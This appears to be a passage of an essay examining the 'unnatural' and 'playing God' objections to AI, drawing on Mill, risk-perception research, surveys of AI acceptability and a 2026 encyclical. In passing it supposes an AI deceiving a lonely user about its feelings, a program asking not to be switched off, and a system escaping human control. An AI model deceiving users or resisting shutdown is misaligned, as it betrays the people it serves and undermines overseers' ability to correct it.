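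The researchers inferred that part of the preference is moral or aesthetic and does not depend on expected benefits. But this inference has the same weakness as the surveys of GM food, because people may not accept the premise. People who are told that a natural and a synthetic vitamin are chemically identical still tend to think the natural one is safer, and some may doubt that the two could be identical.

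A preference is much weaker than a moral objection. Someone can prefer spring water to purified tap water without thinking the water company has done anything wrong.

### Tampering with nature

Research on nuclear power comes closer to a moral objection. In the late 1970s, psychologists proposed that people fear a technology mainly because it is new and fills them with dread. The Swedish psychologist Lennart Sjöberg thought this explanation was incomplete. His *Perceived risk and tampering with nature* (2000) used two large surveys, one about nuclear waste and one about a disaster like Chernobyl. The more people thought nuclear technology tampered with nature, the riskier they considered it, and this belief predicted perceived risk much better than novelty and dread did. Sjöberg's *Factors in Risk Perception* (2000) likewise found that adding "unnatural risk" to the older model improved it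 considerably.

If people who see tampering also see danger, the same person will often have both Ingrid's and Paul's objections. The surveys can't show which perception comes first. Sjöberg (2002), in *Perceived information technology risks and attitudes*, criticises earlier researchers for inferring causes from correlations, and suspects that dread results from perceived risk rather than causing it. The same may be true of tampering. A person already frightened of nuclear waste may use the word "unnatural" to express that fear.

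It is also unclear what these surveys measure. *Tampering with Nature* (Hoogendoorn, Sütterlin and Siegrist, 2021) reviewed the research and found that tampering was a strong predictor of how people judge technologies, and sometimes the strongest. It also found that nobody had clearly defined tampering and that researchers often used the term interchangeably with naturalness. The review suggests that tampering is related to morality and to whether people think a technology is controllable. If the idea of tampering already includes moral disapproval, we would expect it to predict opposition.

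Raimi, Wolske and colleagues (2020), in *The Aversion to Tampering with Nature (ATN) Scale*, developed a short questionnaire to measure discomfort with tampering with nature. People with higher scores were more opposed to six activities that the public regards as tampering: geoengineering, GM organisms, pesticides, cloning, gene therapy and nanoparticles. The scores also predicted how much people donated to a cause that opposed tampering, and donations are better evidence than another survey answer. AI is not among the six activities, all of which intervene in living things, the climate or matter. Aversion to tampering is related to aversion to playing God, but Waytz and Young (2019) found that people see some practices as tampering with nature but not as playing God.

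Artificiality alone does not determine which technologies people want to abolish. In December 1864, a few weeks after the railway between Stockholm and Malmö opened, a freight train ran into a passenger train and killed seven people. The press covered the accident for months, but Swedes did not demand an end to railways, although many later demanded an end to nuclear power. Sjöberg suggests that they tolerated railways because they had no good alternative. In more recent surveys, respondents thought that society could easily replace genetic engineering but not information technology.

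Swedes surveyed in 1999 also saw the risks of information technology, such as viruses and credit card fraud, mainly as risks to other people. Sjöberg takes this to mean that they thought they could protect themselves. That confidence may not extend to advanced AI, since being careful online would not protect anyone from a system that escapes human control.

### The argument and its premises

As an argument for stopping AI, the objection needs two premises and a conclusion:

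1. Developing AI is unnatural.
2. It is wrong to do what is unnatural.
3. Therefore it is wrong to develop AI.

The conclusion follows only if "unnatural" has the same meaning in both premises. What Comstock calls the unnaturalness objection contains only the first premise, applied to genetic engineering. Justifying a ban also requires something like the second.

The philosopher John Stuart Mill made the best-known attack on the second premise in his 1874 essay *On Nature*. Mill distinguishes two main senses of "nature". The first is everything that exists and happens, including what people do. In this sense, a steamship obeys the laws of nature as fully as a floating tree does, and someone who swallows poison follows nature as closely as someone who eats dinner. Nothing anyone does is unnatural in this sense, so the first premise is false.

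In the other sense, nature is whatever happens without deliberate human action. AI is clearly unnatural in this sense, but so are ploughs, clothes and lightning rods. Mill argues that a rule against altering nature is irrational because all useful action alters it. He also thinks that imitating nature would be immoral, since nature eventually kills everyone, often after long suffering, and starves and burns people whether or not they deserve it. Anyone who believed that natural harms served a wise purpose would have to condemn curing a toothache or putting up an umbrella.

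The argument also fails on the other meanings of "unnatural". If the word means abnormal, the second premise implies that great courage and generosity are wrong, because they are rare. If it means contrary to purpose, the argument needs an account of what that purpose is. Mill considers the view that God gave things their purposes and replies that an all-powerful God must intend everything that happens. If God's power is limited and he wants only what is good, people can discover his intentions only by working out what promotes the general good, so the appeal to nature adds nothing.

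Unnaturalness is most promising as a moral objection when it means inauthenticity. Mill allows that naturalness in a person is a virtue when it means the absence of pretence, but he thinks "sincerity" is the better word. An AI system that deceives a lonely person about its feelings may well wrong them, but the objection would be to the deception rather than to unnaturalness.

Mill concedes that an act already wrong for some other reason may be worse if it is also unnatural, in the sense that it violates a strong feeling most people have. His reason is that the wrongdoer had to overcome that feeling. On this view, unnaturalness cannot make an innocent act wrong.

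Someone who objects to AI could reply that Mill has attacked the extreme view that people should never alter nature. They may instead think that naturalness is one good among many, and that it matters in raising children but not in keeping off the rain. The example of the umbrella does not refute this weaker view. But its defenders still have to explain why nature should guide people in one case and not in the other, and Mill suspected that they pick whichever parts of nature suit what they already believe.

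Comstock asks whether critics of genetic engineering would apply their principles elsewhere. He examines 14 versions of the unnaturalness objection and groups them under four claims: that genetic engineers play God, invent world-changing technology, illegitimately cross species boundaries and turn life into a commodity. He argues that a ban on technology that gives people unprecedented power would have ruled out agriculture, which made writing, philosophy and government possible. He also doubts that species have rigid boundaries, and he notes that farmers have treated living things as commodities for centuries by selling wheat and pigs.

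These comparisons work against people who accept ordinary farming, but have less force against someone prepared to condemn both farming and genetic engineering. Comstock acknowledges that some religious traditions never accepted the buying and selling of life and could treat genetic engineering as a chance to reverse course. Still, argument can move a person who objects on principle, as it did Comstock himself. He had opposed agricultural biotechnology in a series of articles, and says he changed his mind partly because the intrinsic objections were so weak.

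### Naturalness as a record of what people have tried

The best reply to Mill and Comstock is that naturalness is a rough guide to what people have tried for a long time, even if unnatural things are not wrong in themselves. If a plant people have eaten for a thousand years caused sudden death, people would know by now. A new food has no such record, so it makes sense to be more careful with it.

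Comstock accepts a version of this. He thinks it is rational for healthy people with plenty to eat to give extra weight to bad news about a new food, because they gain little from eating it. Mill describes something similar but attributes it to fear of the gods. He says people were frightened of each new interference with nature until they learned from experience that the gods would not punish them for it.

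Long use is an imperfect guide to safety, because it reveals quick and obvious harms better than slow ones. People smoked tobacco for centuries before researchers established that it causes lung cancer. A record of long use is also only a substitute for better evidence. If careful trials show that a new food is safe, its novelty no longer counts against it.

This makes the reply consequentialist. It gives Ingrid a reason to be cautious but doesn't address the objection of Paul, who would object even to a safe technology. It also applies unevenly to AI, since people have decades of experience with spam filters but none with a system more capable than any human. People learned what was safe to eat by trial and error, but that method depends on most of them surviving the errors, and Ingrid worries that an error with advanced AI might kill everyone.

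### What "unnatural" can mean for software

Most AI does not alter organisms, so the meaning of "unnatural" that matters most for GM food hardly applies. Comstock's point about species boundaries has no obvious counterpart in AI either, although his points about world-changing technology and commodities do. AI is man-made, but so are spreadsheets, which people don't generally call a violation of nature.

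Shoppers' moral opposition to GM food weakens when they understand why it was created and the seller openly presents it as man-made. This suggests that people object less to artificial things than to artificial versions of things they think should be natural. Few people think software should be natural, but many may think so about love, birth and the care of children. If so, they will call AI unnatural when it takes over one of these, but not when it does accounting.

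The ratings that Eriksson and colleagues collected for 100 uses of AI fit this pattern. The table gives average acceptability, on a scale from 1 (completely unacceptable) to 7 (completely acceptable), and the percentage of raters who ticked each quality.

| Use or treatment of AI | Acceptability | Risky | Beneficial | Dishonest | Unnatural |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Romantic relationship with an AI robot | 1.89 | 42% | 11% | 26% | 97% |
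| AI version of oneself that interacts with others after one's death | 2.42 | 30% | 20% | 30% | 92% |
| AI robot that cares for children | 1.89 | 86% | 15% | 11% | 78% |
| Employer requiring staff to be courteous to AI | 4.45 | 6% | 31% | 5% | 65% |
| Merging with AI to enhance one's mind | 2.70 | 57% | 28% | 17% | 64% |
| Merging with AI to regain lost physical abilities | 4.36 | 38% | 63% | 5% | 44% |
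| AI-improved online dating profile | 3.23 | 19% | 48% | 84% | 35% |
| Company giving AI false training data to bias its results | 1.50 | 57% | 45% | 95% | 34% |
| AI that manages personal finances | 4.25 | 79% | 44% | 1% | 7% |

Everything on the list is equally artificial, so participants cannot have used "unnatural" to mean man-made. A robot body made little difference, since 91% also called a romance with a purely virtual AI unnatural. Participants were more tolerant of merging with AI to restore an ability than to gain a new one, as we would expect if they were thinking about how the body normally works.

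They also distinguished unnaturalness from dishonesty. Most thought the improved dating profile was dishonest, but only about a third thought it was unnatural, and across all 100 items the two qualities correlated at only 0.10. Most people therefore do not seem to have meant inauthenticity, at least in the sense of pretending to be what one isn't, when they called something unnatural.

### How much unnaturalness predicts

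Each of the 589 participants rated 12 items, drawn at random from either 50 personal or 50 organisational ones, so about 70 people judged each item. The researchers had used a pilot survey to narrow 12 possible moral considerations to the five that best predicted acceptability.

They then tested how well these five qualities predicted the average acceptability of each item, using a model fitted to the other 99. The model explained 91.4% of the variation in acceptability between items, far above the 50% the researchers had set in advance as their standard. A model using only risk and benefit explained 69.6%. In the 2026 journal version of the study, Eriksson and colleagues again reported that all five qualities improved the predictions.

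The drop of about 22 percentage points is evidence that people judge AI by more than its risks and benefits. But it comes from removing three qualities at once, so unnaturalness cannot take all the credit. Its separate weight appears in regressions for three groups of items:

| Group | Items | Coefficient for unnaturalness |
|---|---|---|
| Personal uses | 40 | −1.59 |
| Organisational uses | 40 | −2.62 |
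| Ways of treating AI | 20 | −2.74 |

Each coefficient is the predicted change in acceptability if the share of people who call an item unnatural rises from none to all and the other four qualities stay the same. For organisational uses, unnaturalness had the largest coefficient of the five, ahead of dishonesty (−2.27) and risk (−1.64). For personal uses, benefit (2.72) had more weight than unnaturalness. The third group covers conduct towards AI, such as thanking an assistant or shutting down a system that claims to be conscious. Its estimate is less certain because it is based on only 20 items.

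A romantic relationship with a robot illustrates the calculation. The model for personal uses starts from 3.90 and adjusts for risk, benefit, dishonesty, unnaturalness and reduced accountability, in that order:

3.90 − (1.04 × 0.42) + (2.72 × 0.11) − (1.16 × 0.26) − (1.59 × 0.97) − (0.11 × 0.12) ≈ 1.91

The actual average was 1.89. Unnaturalness lowers the prediction by 1.54 points and risk lowers it by only 0.44, so fear of harm contributes little to the prediction that people will reject robot romance.

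Unnaturalness correlated only weakly with risk (0.18), so people meant more by "unnatural" than "dangerous". Its correlation with benefit was much stronger (−0.62). People tend to call a use of AI unnatural when they see little point in it. They may deny that it could do any good because they find it unnatural, or they may be readier to call it unnatural because it seems useless.

### Does "unnatural" just mean "bad"?

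Participants do not seem to have ticked "unnatural" simply to express disapproval. Only 34% called biased training data unnatural, although it was among the least acceptable items on the list. Compulsory courtesy towards AI was fairly acceptable on average, but 65% called it unnatural. People who accepted an item and people who rejected it also agreed somewhat about which items were unnatural, with a correlation of 0.55.

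Eriksson and colleagues also ran a stricter check. They gave equal weight to people who accepted an item and people who rejected it, so that no item could look more unnatural just because more people disapproved of it. The five qualities then predicted 46.6% of the variation in acceptability, about half the original figure.

So the qualities do more than restate the verdict, but much of the original fit may have come from people ticking bad qualities for things they disliked. Some of the fall could also be noise, because few people found the most unpopular items acceptable, which makes the average ratings for those items unreliable. The 46.6% covers all five qualities together, so it does not show how much of the weight of unnaturalness remains.

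The model is also limited because it predicts averages, not individual motives. Averaging removes most of the disagreement between people, which makes any pattern look clearer. Sjöberg makes this criticism of older research on risk, where models that seemed to explain 60% or more of the variation in perceived risk explained about 20% when applied to individuals. In the AI study, differences between items accounted for 36.7% of the variation in individual judgements, so a model that explains 91.4% of those differences explains roughly a third of the total variation. Robot romance could be rated both the most unnatural item and one of the least acceptable even if many people rejected it for reasons other than unnaturalness.

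People who had experience of a particular use of AI tended to find it less unnatural and more acceptable. This could be because "unnatural" partly means unfamiliar, in which case some objections should fade as AI spreads. But the causation could also run the other way, since people who never thought AI companions were unnatural are presumably more willing to try one.

### An account with only risk and benefit

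A German study seems to have given people no way to object to AI as unnatural. In *Mapping Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence*, Brauner, Glawe and colleagues (2024) asked a representative sample of 1,100 people to rate statements about what AI might do or become in the next decade, such as "AI raises living standards". Each person rated 15 of the 71 statements on how likely, risky, useful and socially harmful they were, and on whether they were positive or negative overall.

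Perceived risk and benefit together explained 96.4% of the variation in the overall ratings of the 71 statements. Benefit (standardised coefficient 0.710) had more weight than risk (−0.504). Likelihood had no significant relationship with the ratings. The researchers dropped social harm from the analysis because it was almost indistinguishable from risk.

This is weaker evidence against unnaturalness as an objection than it appears, because Brauner and colleagues never asked about it. If Germans also see little benefit in what strikes them as unnatural, their benefit ratings could reflect that objection. For example, respondents rated the statement that AI will create valuable works of art that people trade for money as among the safest possibilities and also among the least useful. Some of them may have meant that a machine has no business making art, but they couldn't say so on the scales.

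The questions also made a close fit likely. People who call something useful will rarely also call it negative, and the two ratings had a correlation of 0.904. Some statements, such as "AI improves our health", already include a benefit. Others describe events, such as criminals misusing AI, where unnaturalness hardly arises. Eriksson and colleagues suggest that risk and benefit gave a weaker fit in their own study because they asked about human decisions to use or treat AI in particular ways, which people may judge by more than the results. Their tick-boxes were also cruder than the German survey's six-point scales, which could account for some of the difference.

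Both results provide little evidence about whether people object to AI development as unnatural. The German respondents judged whether various outcomes would be good or bad, not whether anyone should bring them about. None of the 100 items in the American study is about whether companies should build more powerful systems.

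## "Playing God": what the objection means and what it predicts

People who call AI unnatural mostly object to what it does, such as taking the place of a lover or a parent, while those who accuse its developers of playing God may object to building it at all. The phrase seems to have entered ethical debate through medicine, where critics used it to describe doctors who decided which patients would get scarce treatments. Critics have since applied it to genetic engineering, nanotechnology and proposals to cool the climate. When Louise Brown, the first baby conceived by in vitro fertilisation (IVF), was born in 1978, many people called the procedure unnatural or said it usurped God's role, as *The Promise of CRISPR for Human Germline Editing* recounts.

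The accusation can mean that developers are taking over a deity's role, acting beyond human knowledge, or holding power over people they do not answer to. It can also mean that they have lost the humility that comes from seeing life as a gift. Only some of these meanings would give Paul a reason to oppose safe AI.

### A role reserved for God

Taken literally, playing God means doing what only a god may do. *Is the creation of artificial life morally significant?* describes this religious version as the view that people should stay out of certain parts of the natural world whatever the likely consequences, which makes the objection absolutist.

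The "playing God" objection has little force for people who do not believe in a god. In *Playing God* (2022), the philosopher Massimiliano Simons quotes Gordon Graham, who asks how anyone could usurp the function of a God who does not exist. Believers also face a difficulty, because they need to know which tasks God has reserved. Someone who accepts chess programs but thinks that only God may create an intelligent being has to say where the line between the two lies. The supposed boundary has also moved as human abilities have grown. IVF, for example, is now routine medicine. Critics suspect that objectors assign to God whatever people cannot yet do.

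Many religious people do not see a strict boundary between God's role and ours. According to *Ethical perspectives on modifying animals*, some theologians believe that God made humans as co-creators, and do not object to genetic engineering as such. Lutherans learn to carry out God's will through their own actions, so they may regard some interventions as a duty.

According to *Rethinking Geoengineering Governance Utilizing the Playing God Argument*, Laura Hartman, who has written on the ethics of climate engineering, divides the accusation into three claims: that God has reserved certain tasks, that people who undertake them do wrong, and that bad consequences will probably follow. The first two claims could be true even if the third were false. A believer who makes all three has both Paul's objection and Ingrid's.

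### The Pope's encyclical on AI

A religious critic of AI need not say that building it usurps God's role. The Vatican's official release notice, *Encyclical Letter “Magnifica Humanitas” of Pope Leo XIV* (2026), describes the subject of the encyclical (a formal teaching letter) as "safeguarding the human person in the time of artificial intelligence", which points to an argument from human dignity. Leo XIV signed the letter on 15 May 2026, the 135th anniversary of *Rerum Novarum*, Leo XIII's letter on the condition of workers. The date suggests that the Pope is also concerned with what AI will do to people's lives.

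The encyclical discusses human limits through two biblical stories. It contrasts the Tower of Babel, whose builders tried to reach heaven until God scattered them, with Nehemiah, who led the rebuilding of Jerusalem's walls. The contrast seems to concern the spirit in which people build and whom their work serves. Nehemiah was a builder too, so it can hardly mean that people should not build, or that nobody may create AI.

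Chopra-McGowan (2026), in *What ‘Magnifica Humanitas’ misunderstood about The Tower of Babel, Nehemiah and A.I.*, objects that the biblical traditions do not support such a neat opposition between Babel and Nehemiah. The stories give her objection some support. In Genesis, God says he is stopping the builders because nothing they plan will be impossible for them, which is a worry about power as much as about pride. Nehemiah ends his book by cursing and beating men who married foreign women.

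### Acting beyond human knowledge

People who do not believe in God can still accuse others of playing God. The philosopher C. A. J. Coady suggests that they think of the attributes God would have if he existed, and object when people act as though they had those attributes. Moti Mizrahi, another philosopher, lists the attributes as unlimited knowledge, power and goodness. The argument then runs as follows:

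1. A god would know everything that would follow from using this technology, and could control it.
2. People do not know this and may lose control.
3. Using the technology safely requires such knowledge and control.
4. So people who use it are acting as though they were gods.

This fits AI well because developers may be unable to predict what a system more capable than they are would do. But it is Ingrid's objection in religious language. If developers could reliably predict and control the system, the third step would no longer count against them.

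Simons also asks how much knowledge would be enough. Nobody can foresee all the effects of a new medicine or a new tax, yet people do not usually call introducing one playing God. The philosopher Mark Bedau has a possible answer for synthetic biology, the design of new organisms or parts of them. Living systems evolve, and their parts interact to produce behaviour that no one could have predicted from the parts alone, so more research may never make them predictable. Simons replies that a defender of this view would need to show that no future society could overcome the problem. Simons adds that the argument does not apply to every technology.

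A more modest version of the objection is that people may be overestimating what they know. This is a sensible warning, but it supports testing and caution rather than a permanent ban.

### Power over other people

A doctor with one ventilator and two dying patients has to choose between them. Ruth Chadwick, who wrote one of the first long studies of the phrase, thought that calling this "playing God" clearly expressed disapproval, but that it was not obvious what was wrong with making the decision. Perhaps people are troubled because the doctor decides alone and the patients cannot appeal.

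Ordinary usage supports this reading. Waytz and Young (2019), in *Aversion to playing God and moral condemnation of technology and science*, report a pilot study in which people thought that airline bosses who conspired to fix prices were playing God but not tampering with nature. Presumably these people did not believe that setting air fares is literally God's role. In a later study, one participant wrote that running a small business felt a bit like playing God.

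On this reading, the heads of AI companies play God when a few of them make decisions that will affect everyone. The objection can be about more than consequences, because people may resent a ruler they cannot remove even if he rules well. But it is a familiar political complaint, and the word "God" adds only emphasis. A public vote might answer it, as it might answer an objection about consent.

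### Humility and the sense of life as given

The philosopher Michael Sandel gives a different reason for restraint in *The Case Against Perfection* (2007), a book about genetic enhancement. He fears that people who design their children will stop seeing human abilities as gifts. In a passage that Simons quotes, he argues that this would transform humility, responsibility and solidarity. For example, talented people who know they were lucky have a reason to share what they earn with people who were not. They may forget that reason if they think their parents bought their talents.

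Sandel's worry has little to do with health or safety, so evidence that enhancement was safe would not satisfy him. But part of his argument is a prediction about people's attitudes, which would be wrong if parents who used genetic enhancement turned out to be as humble as anyone else. His worry is also hard to apply to AI, because it is about parents refusing to accept the child they are given, and developers make a chatbot rather than being given one.

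Humility may matter more as a standard for developers. Georgiana Kirkham reads the accusation of playing God as doubt about the accused person's character and motives. *Ethical perspectives on modifying animals* similarly traces it to the ancient Greek idea of hubris, or arrogance, and treats it as a call for modesty that does not rule out genetic modification altogether. Coady, however, warns that the phrase loses its distinctive meaning if it is applied to every kind of wrongdoing. Arrogance alone also could not justify stopping AI, since a humble developer might build the same system.

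### Lines that societies have to draw

Most philosophers who discuss the phrase dismiss it. Simons collects verdicts including "muddle-headed", a "non-starter" and "a facile journalistic cliché". *The view of synthetic biology in the field of ethics* reports a common complaint that people who use the phrase often leave their moral principle unstated, so that it serves as rhetoric instead of argument. Some scientists have happily accepted the charge. James Watson, who helped discover the structure of DNA, asked in 2003 who else was going to play God if scientists did not.

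Simons thinks the critics have refuted a claim that objectors need not make. He interprets the accusation as a defence of symbolic distinctions, such as those between life and death, person and thing, or nature and culture. In reality these are differences of degree. Biologists disagree about whether viruses are alive, and doctors about whether someone whose brain has stopped working is dead. But a society has to draw a sharp line somewhere, because people need to know when to hold a funeral and whom the law protects. Further knowledge would not show where that line really belongs.

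Anyone can challenge such a line by pointing out that it could have been drawn elsewhere. Simons, following thinkers such as René Girard, suggests that societies contain these disputes by treating the line as something humans did not choose. Religion has usually made that possible. Scientists who cross or erase the line claim an authority religion used to have, but they cannot make a new line seem equally beyond dispute. In 2007 the ETC Group, a campaigning organisation, said that the biologist Craig Venter had "breached a societal boundary" by trying to make a synthetic organism, and that God now had competition.

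This lets Paul object to AI without appealing to a god or a catastrophe. A program that talks like a person, remembers a user's troubles and asks not to be switched off blurs the line between persons and things, even if it harms no one. Simons describes the danger as moral disorientation. This is arguably a bad consequence in itself, but safety researchers could not remove it by making the program more reliable.

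The interpretation explains why people might care about a distinction, but it doesn't show that the distinction is worth keeping. Slave-owning societies also drew a sharp line between people and property. Simons accepts that people can criticise one symbolic distinction by appealing to another, as one might when attacking slavery. His theory also makes few predictions, because he holds that every society needs some symbolic distinctions, but not any particular ones. The theory therefore can't be used to predict which technologies people will find disturbing.

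Simons's account predicts that stories will do more than logical argument to persuade people to give up a symbolic distinction, a change he compares to a religious conversion or to coming to like a painting. Biologists who call their work "Creation 2.0" invite the accusation of playing God, and might avoid it by presenting their work as a continuation of practices thousands of years old. In the 2019 results on GM food, arguments about playing God changed few minds, which fits his view, but arguments about safety also changed few.

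### What objectors say when pressed

*Navigating the ‘moral hazard’ argument in synthetic biology’s application* reports that members of the public who object to synthetic biology as "playing God" often cite distinct, quantifiable risks when pressed to explain. They may have been worried about risk from the start, or they may have rejected the act first and then looked for a reason that others would accept.

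*The Promise of CRISPR for Human Germline Editing* also describes how people use the phrase to make other objections. Some use it as another word for "unnatural", and then argue that children conceived without gene editing face fewer risks. Human Genetics Alert, a British campaign group, calls editing embryos playing God and compares its potential for disaster to that of climate change. But other objectors do not mention danger. A 2019 study asked people about altering dairy cattle to be born without horns. About half objected on moral grounds, and one of them said simply that it was playing God, immoral and unethical.

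### Measuring the aversion

Waytz and Young ran what they believe was the first systematic psychological research on the objection. In one study, 82 Americans rated how far each of 19 scientific procedures involved playing God. The procedures included cloning humans and testing a fetus for desirable characteristics. Another 82 rated how morally acceptable the same procedures were. The second group tended to find a procedure less acceptable when the first group had rated it higher on playing God, with a correlation of −0.50.

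Different people gave the two ratings, so nobody could adjust one to match the other. But with only 19 procedures, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.06 to −0.78. People may also say "playing God" about procedures they already condemn, as Waytz and Young acknowledge.

In another study, 365 people gave both ratings for four practices. The correlation was −0.45 for GM organisms, −0.43 for childhood vaccination, −0.25 for drones and −0.17 for technologies that contribute to climate change. The researchers described the drones as aircraft that operate autonomously and fire missiles at enemy targets. This was the closest any of their studies came to AI, and the correlation was weak.

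The definition that these participants read covered several objections: pretending to be a god, trying to control people or events, and interfering in matters beyond the "(appropriate)" sphere of human influence. Someone who dislikes the power that autonomous drones give generals could therefore say on that basis that the drones involve playing God. The word "appropriate" also puts disapproval into the definition, which probably strengthens its correlation with moral judgement.

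Waytz and Young then developed a scale to measure how averse each person is to playing God in general. Participants say how strongly they agree with seven statements, which are roughly as follows:

1. Humans taking on God's role bothers me.
2. Playing God is morally wrong.
3. In some situations, humans should leave control to a higher power.
4. Humans should be free to intervene in everything, even where God plays a part (agreement lowers the score).
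5. God should make decisions about life and death.
6. A non-human authority should govern some areas of life.
7. Some matters are beyond human influence.

People who agreed with one statement tended to agree with the others, so the answers form a consistent scale. But the last statement is about what humans can do, not what they should do. Someone who believes that nobody can stop an earthquake could agree with it without morally objecting to any technology.

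### Giving money away

Among 304 people who decided how to fund various US government agencies, those who scored as more averse to playing God gave less to the National Science Foundation (a standardised coefficient of −0.30). They gave no less to the Department of Labor or the Library of Congress, and more to the Department of Defense and the federal prisons, so the scale does not simply measure a tendency to disapprove of things. Their preference for funding Defense seems at odds with the belief that life and death should be left to God.

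Those choices were imaginary, but others involved real money. Waytz and Young gave 275 people a 30-cent bonus each, which they could keep or share between a charity for stem cell research and one working to reduce gun violence. People more averse to playing God gave less to stem cell research. In another study, 306 people each divided 30 cents between two charities that fight vitamin A deficiency. One promoted golden rice, which is genetically modified to supply the vitamin, and the other used a different approach. The researchers told participants that golden rice was the better solution and that Nobel laureates supported it. People more averse to playing God still favoured the other charity.

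These results are the best evidence here that the aversion affects what people do as well as what they say, but they are weak. The coefficient was −0.13 in both studies, so scores on the scale accounted for less than 2% of the variation in giving. Just over half of the participants in the stem cell study kept all their money, and the statistical significance of the result changed when the researchers left out 11 people who had made unusually large donations. Political ideology explained some of the same variation, and neither ideology nor aversion to playing God clearly predicted giving once the other was taken into account.

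The golden rice result was no longer statistically significant after the researchers controlled for ideology, religiosity and belief in God. They argue that these factors cannot explain the result, since ideology and religiosity were unrelated to the donations. Participants may also have doubted that golden rice was better, in which case choosing the other charity did not mean giving up any benefit.

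### New procedures and familiar ones

If playing God means taking powers that people have not had before, new procedures should seem worse than established ones. Waytz and Young tested this with 494 people, who read about two ways of manipulating processes inside human cells, an established one with known risks and a new one that reduced those risks. Someone who cared only about consequences should have preferred the new one.

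Participants rated the new procedure higher for playing God, with an average of 3.36 on a seven-point scale compared with 3.09, and lower for moral acceptability, at 5.08 compared with 5.26. Waytz and Young give the effect on acceptability as *d* = 0.32, where *d* measures a difference in standard deviations and 0.2 is conventionally small. But they seem to have calculated it from how consistently individuals rated one procedure below the other. Measured against the spread of ratings between people, the 0.18-point gap is about 0.11 standard deviations. Both procedures also scored well above the middle of the acceptability scale.

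This experiment was meant to rule out ordinary fear of risk, but it does not fully do so. Readers may have trusted the established procedure's longer record and doubted that the new one was safer. They rated how novel and acceptable each procedure was, but not how risky.

A follow-up with 903 people makes a general dislike of change a less likely explanation. Some read about the two medical procedures, and others read about an established and a new way of sentencing drug offenders. Participants again found the new medical procedure slightly less acceptable than the old one, but they found the new sentencing practice slightly more acceptable, and it did not seem to them to involve any more playing God. They may simply have disliked current drug sentencing and welcomed an alternative, but they do not seem to have objected to everything new.

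In the last study, of 890 people online, some participants described a time when they or someone they knew had played God, while others described making a meal. All then rated the 19 procedures from the first study. Those who had recalled a case of playing God found the procedures more acceptable, averaging about 4.05 compared with 3.82 in the meal group (*d* = 0.20). Waytz and Young take this as support for the idea that aversion to playing God causes moral disapproval.

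The result might also be explained by who was excluded. As planned, the researchers left out people who said they could not write an example, which left 425 in the two playing-God groups combined and 318 in the meal group. Random assignment should have made the first number about twice the second. If people who hate the idea of playing God were less willing to think of an example, excluding them would have raised the average. Waytz and Young report that the uneven numbers do not account for the effect.

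Participants may also have taken the phrase "playing God" less seriously because of the cases they wrote about. One remembered deciding as a child which garden insects to kill, and another remembered giving birth. Waytz and Young suggest that playing God may have come to seem "less novel or risky", in which case part of the effect came from a change in perceived danger.

### Does the aversion depend on religion?

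Waytz and Young argue that aversion to playing God is distinct from religious belief. In their view, people object to human control wherever they think God, fate or nature is already responsible. They found the aversion among people at every level of religiosity, and in most of their studies, religiosity and belief in God did not explain its link with disapproval of science.

The scale makes this hard to judge. Four of its seven statements mention God and a fifth mentions a higher power. An atheist who opposes cloning can hardly agree that God should make decisions about life and death, so will score lower than a believer with the same objection. One study and the pilot found no relationship between scores and religiosity. Where the researchers did find one, more religious people were usually more averse to playing God.

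All the participants were Americans recruited online, and most of the samples were young and mainly male. Waytz and Young expect the aversion to influence opposition to AI and human-like robots, but they did not test this.

### American views on the power to create AI

*U.S. Public Attitudes on Artificial Intelligence* (Eom, Mackey and colleagues, 2026) reports a more recent survey that asked about AI directly. A team based at the University of Wisconsin–Madison surveyed a nationally representative sample of 2,519 American adults online in October 2025. Several of the survey's statements expressed ideas similar to "playing God", though none used those words.

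| Statement | Agree | Neither | Disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI in science and technology will make it too hard to say what is human | 64.4% | 16.9% | 18.6% |
| It will cross boundaries that nobody should ever cross | 59.4% | 21.7% | 18.9% |
| It will let us control nature in ways humans shouldn't | 39.7% | 28.1% | 32.0% |
| Humanity should not have the power to create AI | 28.9% | 24.9% | 46.2% |
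| Creating AI is wrong regardless of the potential benefits | 26.5% | 24.0% | 49.5% |
| Given the potential benefits, not creating AI would be irresponsible | 35.6% | 30.6% | 33.8% |

Most Americans expect AI to cross forbidden boundaries, but fewer than a third would deny humanity the power to create it. At least 30% of respondents must have agreed with the first idea but not the second. They may have been thinking of particular uses, such as surveillance or weapons, that they would ban without banning AI itself. The question about boundaries did not specify which ones, so someone could agree just as readily out of concern about privacy as about usurping God.

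The statement about what is human drew the most agreement in the table, roughly as Simons would expect if people are defending the distinction between persons and things. This support is weaker than it looks, because someone worried about fake videos and automated scams could also agree with the statement.

Fewer people worried about control over nature. Eom and colleagues describe Americans as sceptical that AI will give humans improper control over nature, but more of their respondents agreed that it would than disagreed.

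The 26.5% who said that creating AI is wrong regardless of its benefits may not all be categorical opponents, because the statement did not ask them to assume that the risks were small. Ingrid could agree with it because she thinks no benefit would make up for the loss of everyone. Most of those who agreed did not agree strongly, since only 7.1% of the whole sample did.

Some answers are also hard to reconcile. Only 24.2% agreed that creating AI "is a matter of right and wrong", slightly fewer than the share who called it wrong whatever its benefits, so a few people must have called it wrong without agreeing that it was a moral matter. They may have misread a statement or used "wrong" to mean unwise.

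The survey's published tables give only the total for each statement, so they show little about how these views relate to support for AI research. The breakdown by party is also unreliable for this purpose, because its figures for AI research seem to repeat those for federal funding of that research. Both sets of figures show total support at 46.5%, while the main table shows support for research at 61.2%.

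Respondents first read a description of AI that mentioned self-driving cars, apps that recognise faces in photographs, and music recommendations, so their answers may not show what they think of building far more capable systems.

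## Repugnance as moral evidence, and the case of human cloning

People who accuse scientists of playing God often struggle to say what is wrong with it. Critics conclude that they have no real objection, but the American bioethicist Leon Kass, in *The Wisdom of Repugnance* (1998), thinks they may have noticed a wrong that is hard to put into words. He published the first version of the essay in June 1997, just over three months after the news that scientists in Scotland had cloned a sheep, and argued in it for a permanent ban on cloning human beings.

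### Kass's argument

Kass thinks that in crucial cases repugnance expresses a wisdom that reason cannot fully articulate, though he concedes that revulsion "is not an argument" and that people now accept some things that used to repel them. He asks whether any argument is adequate to our horror at incest between a father and a consenting daughter, or at eating human flesh. Someone who objected to incest only because of the genetic risks to children would seem to have missed why it is wrong.

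His reasoning runs roughly as follows:

1. If people generally react to an act with horror, that is evidence that the act is wrong, even if they cannot say why.
2. People generally react to human cloning with horror.
3. So there is evidence that cloning is wrong, and its defenders have to show that the horror is mere timidity or superstition.

This does not prove that cloning is wrong. It moves the burden of proof, and defenders of cloning could in principle meet it.

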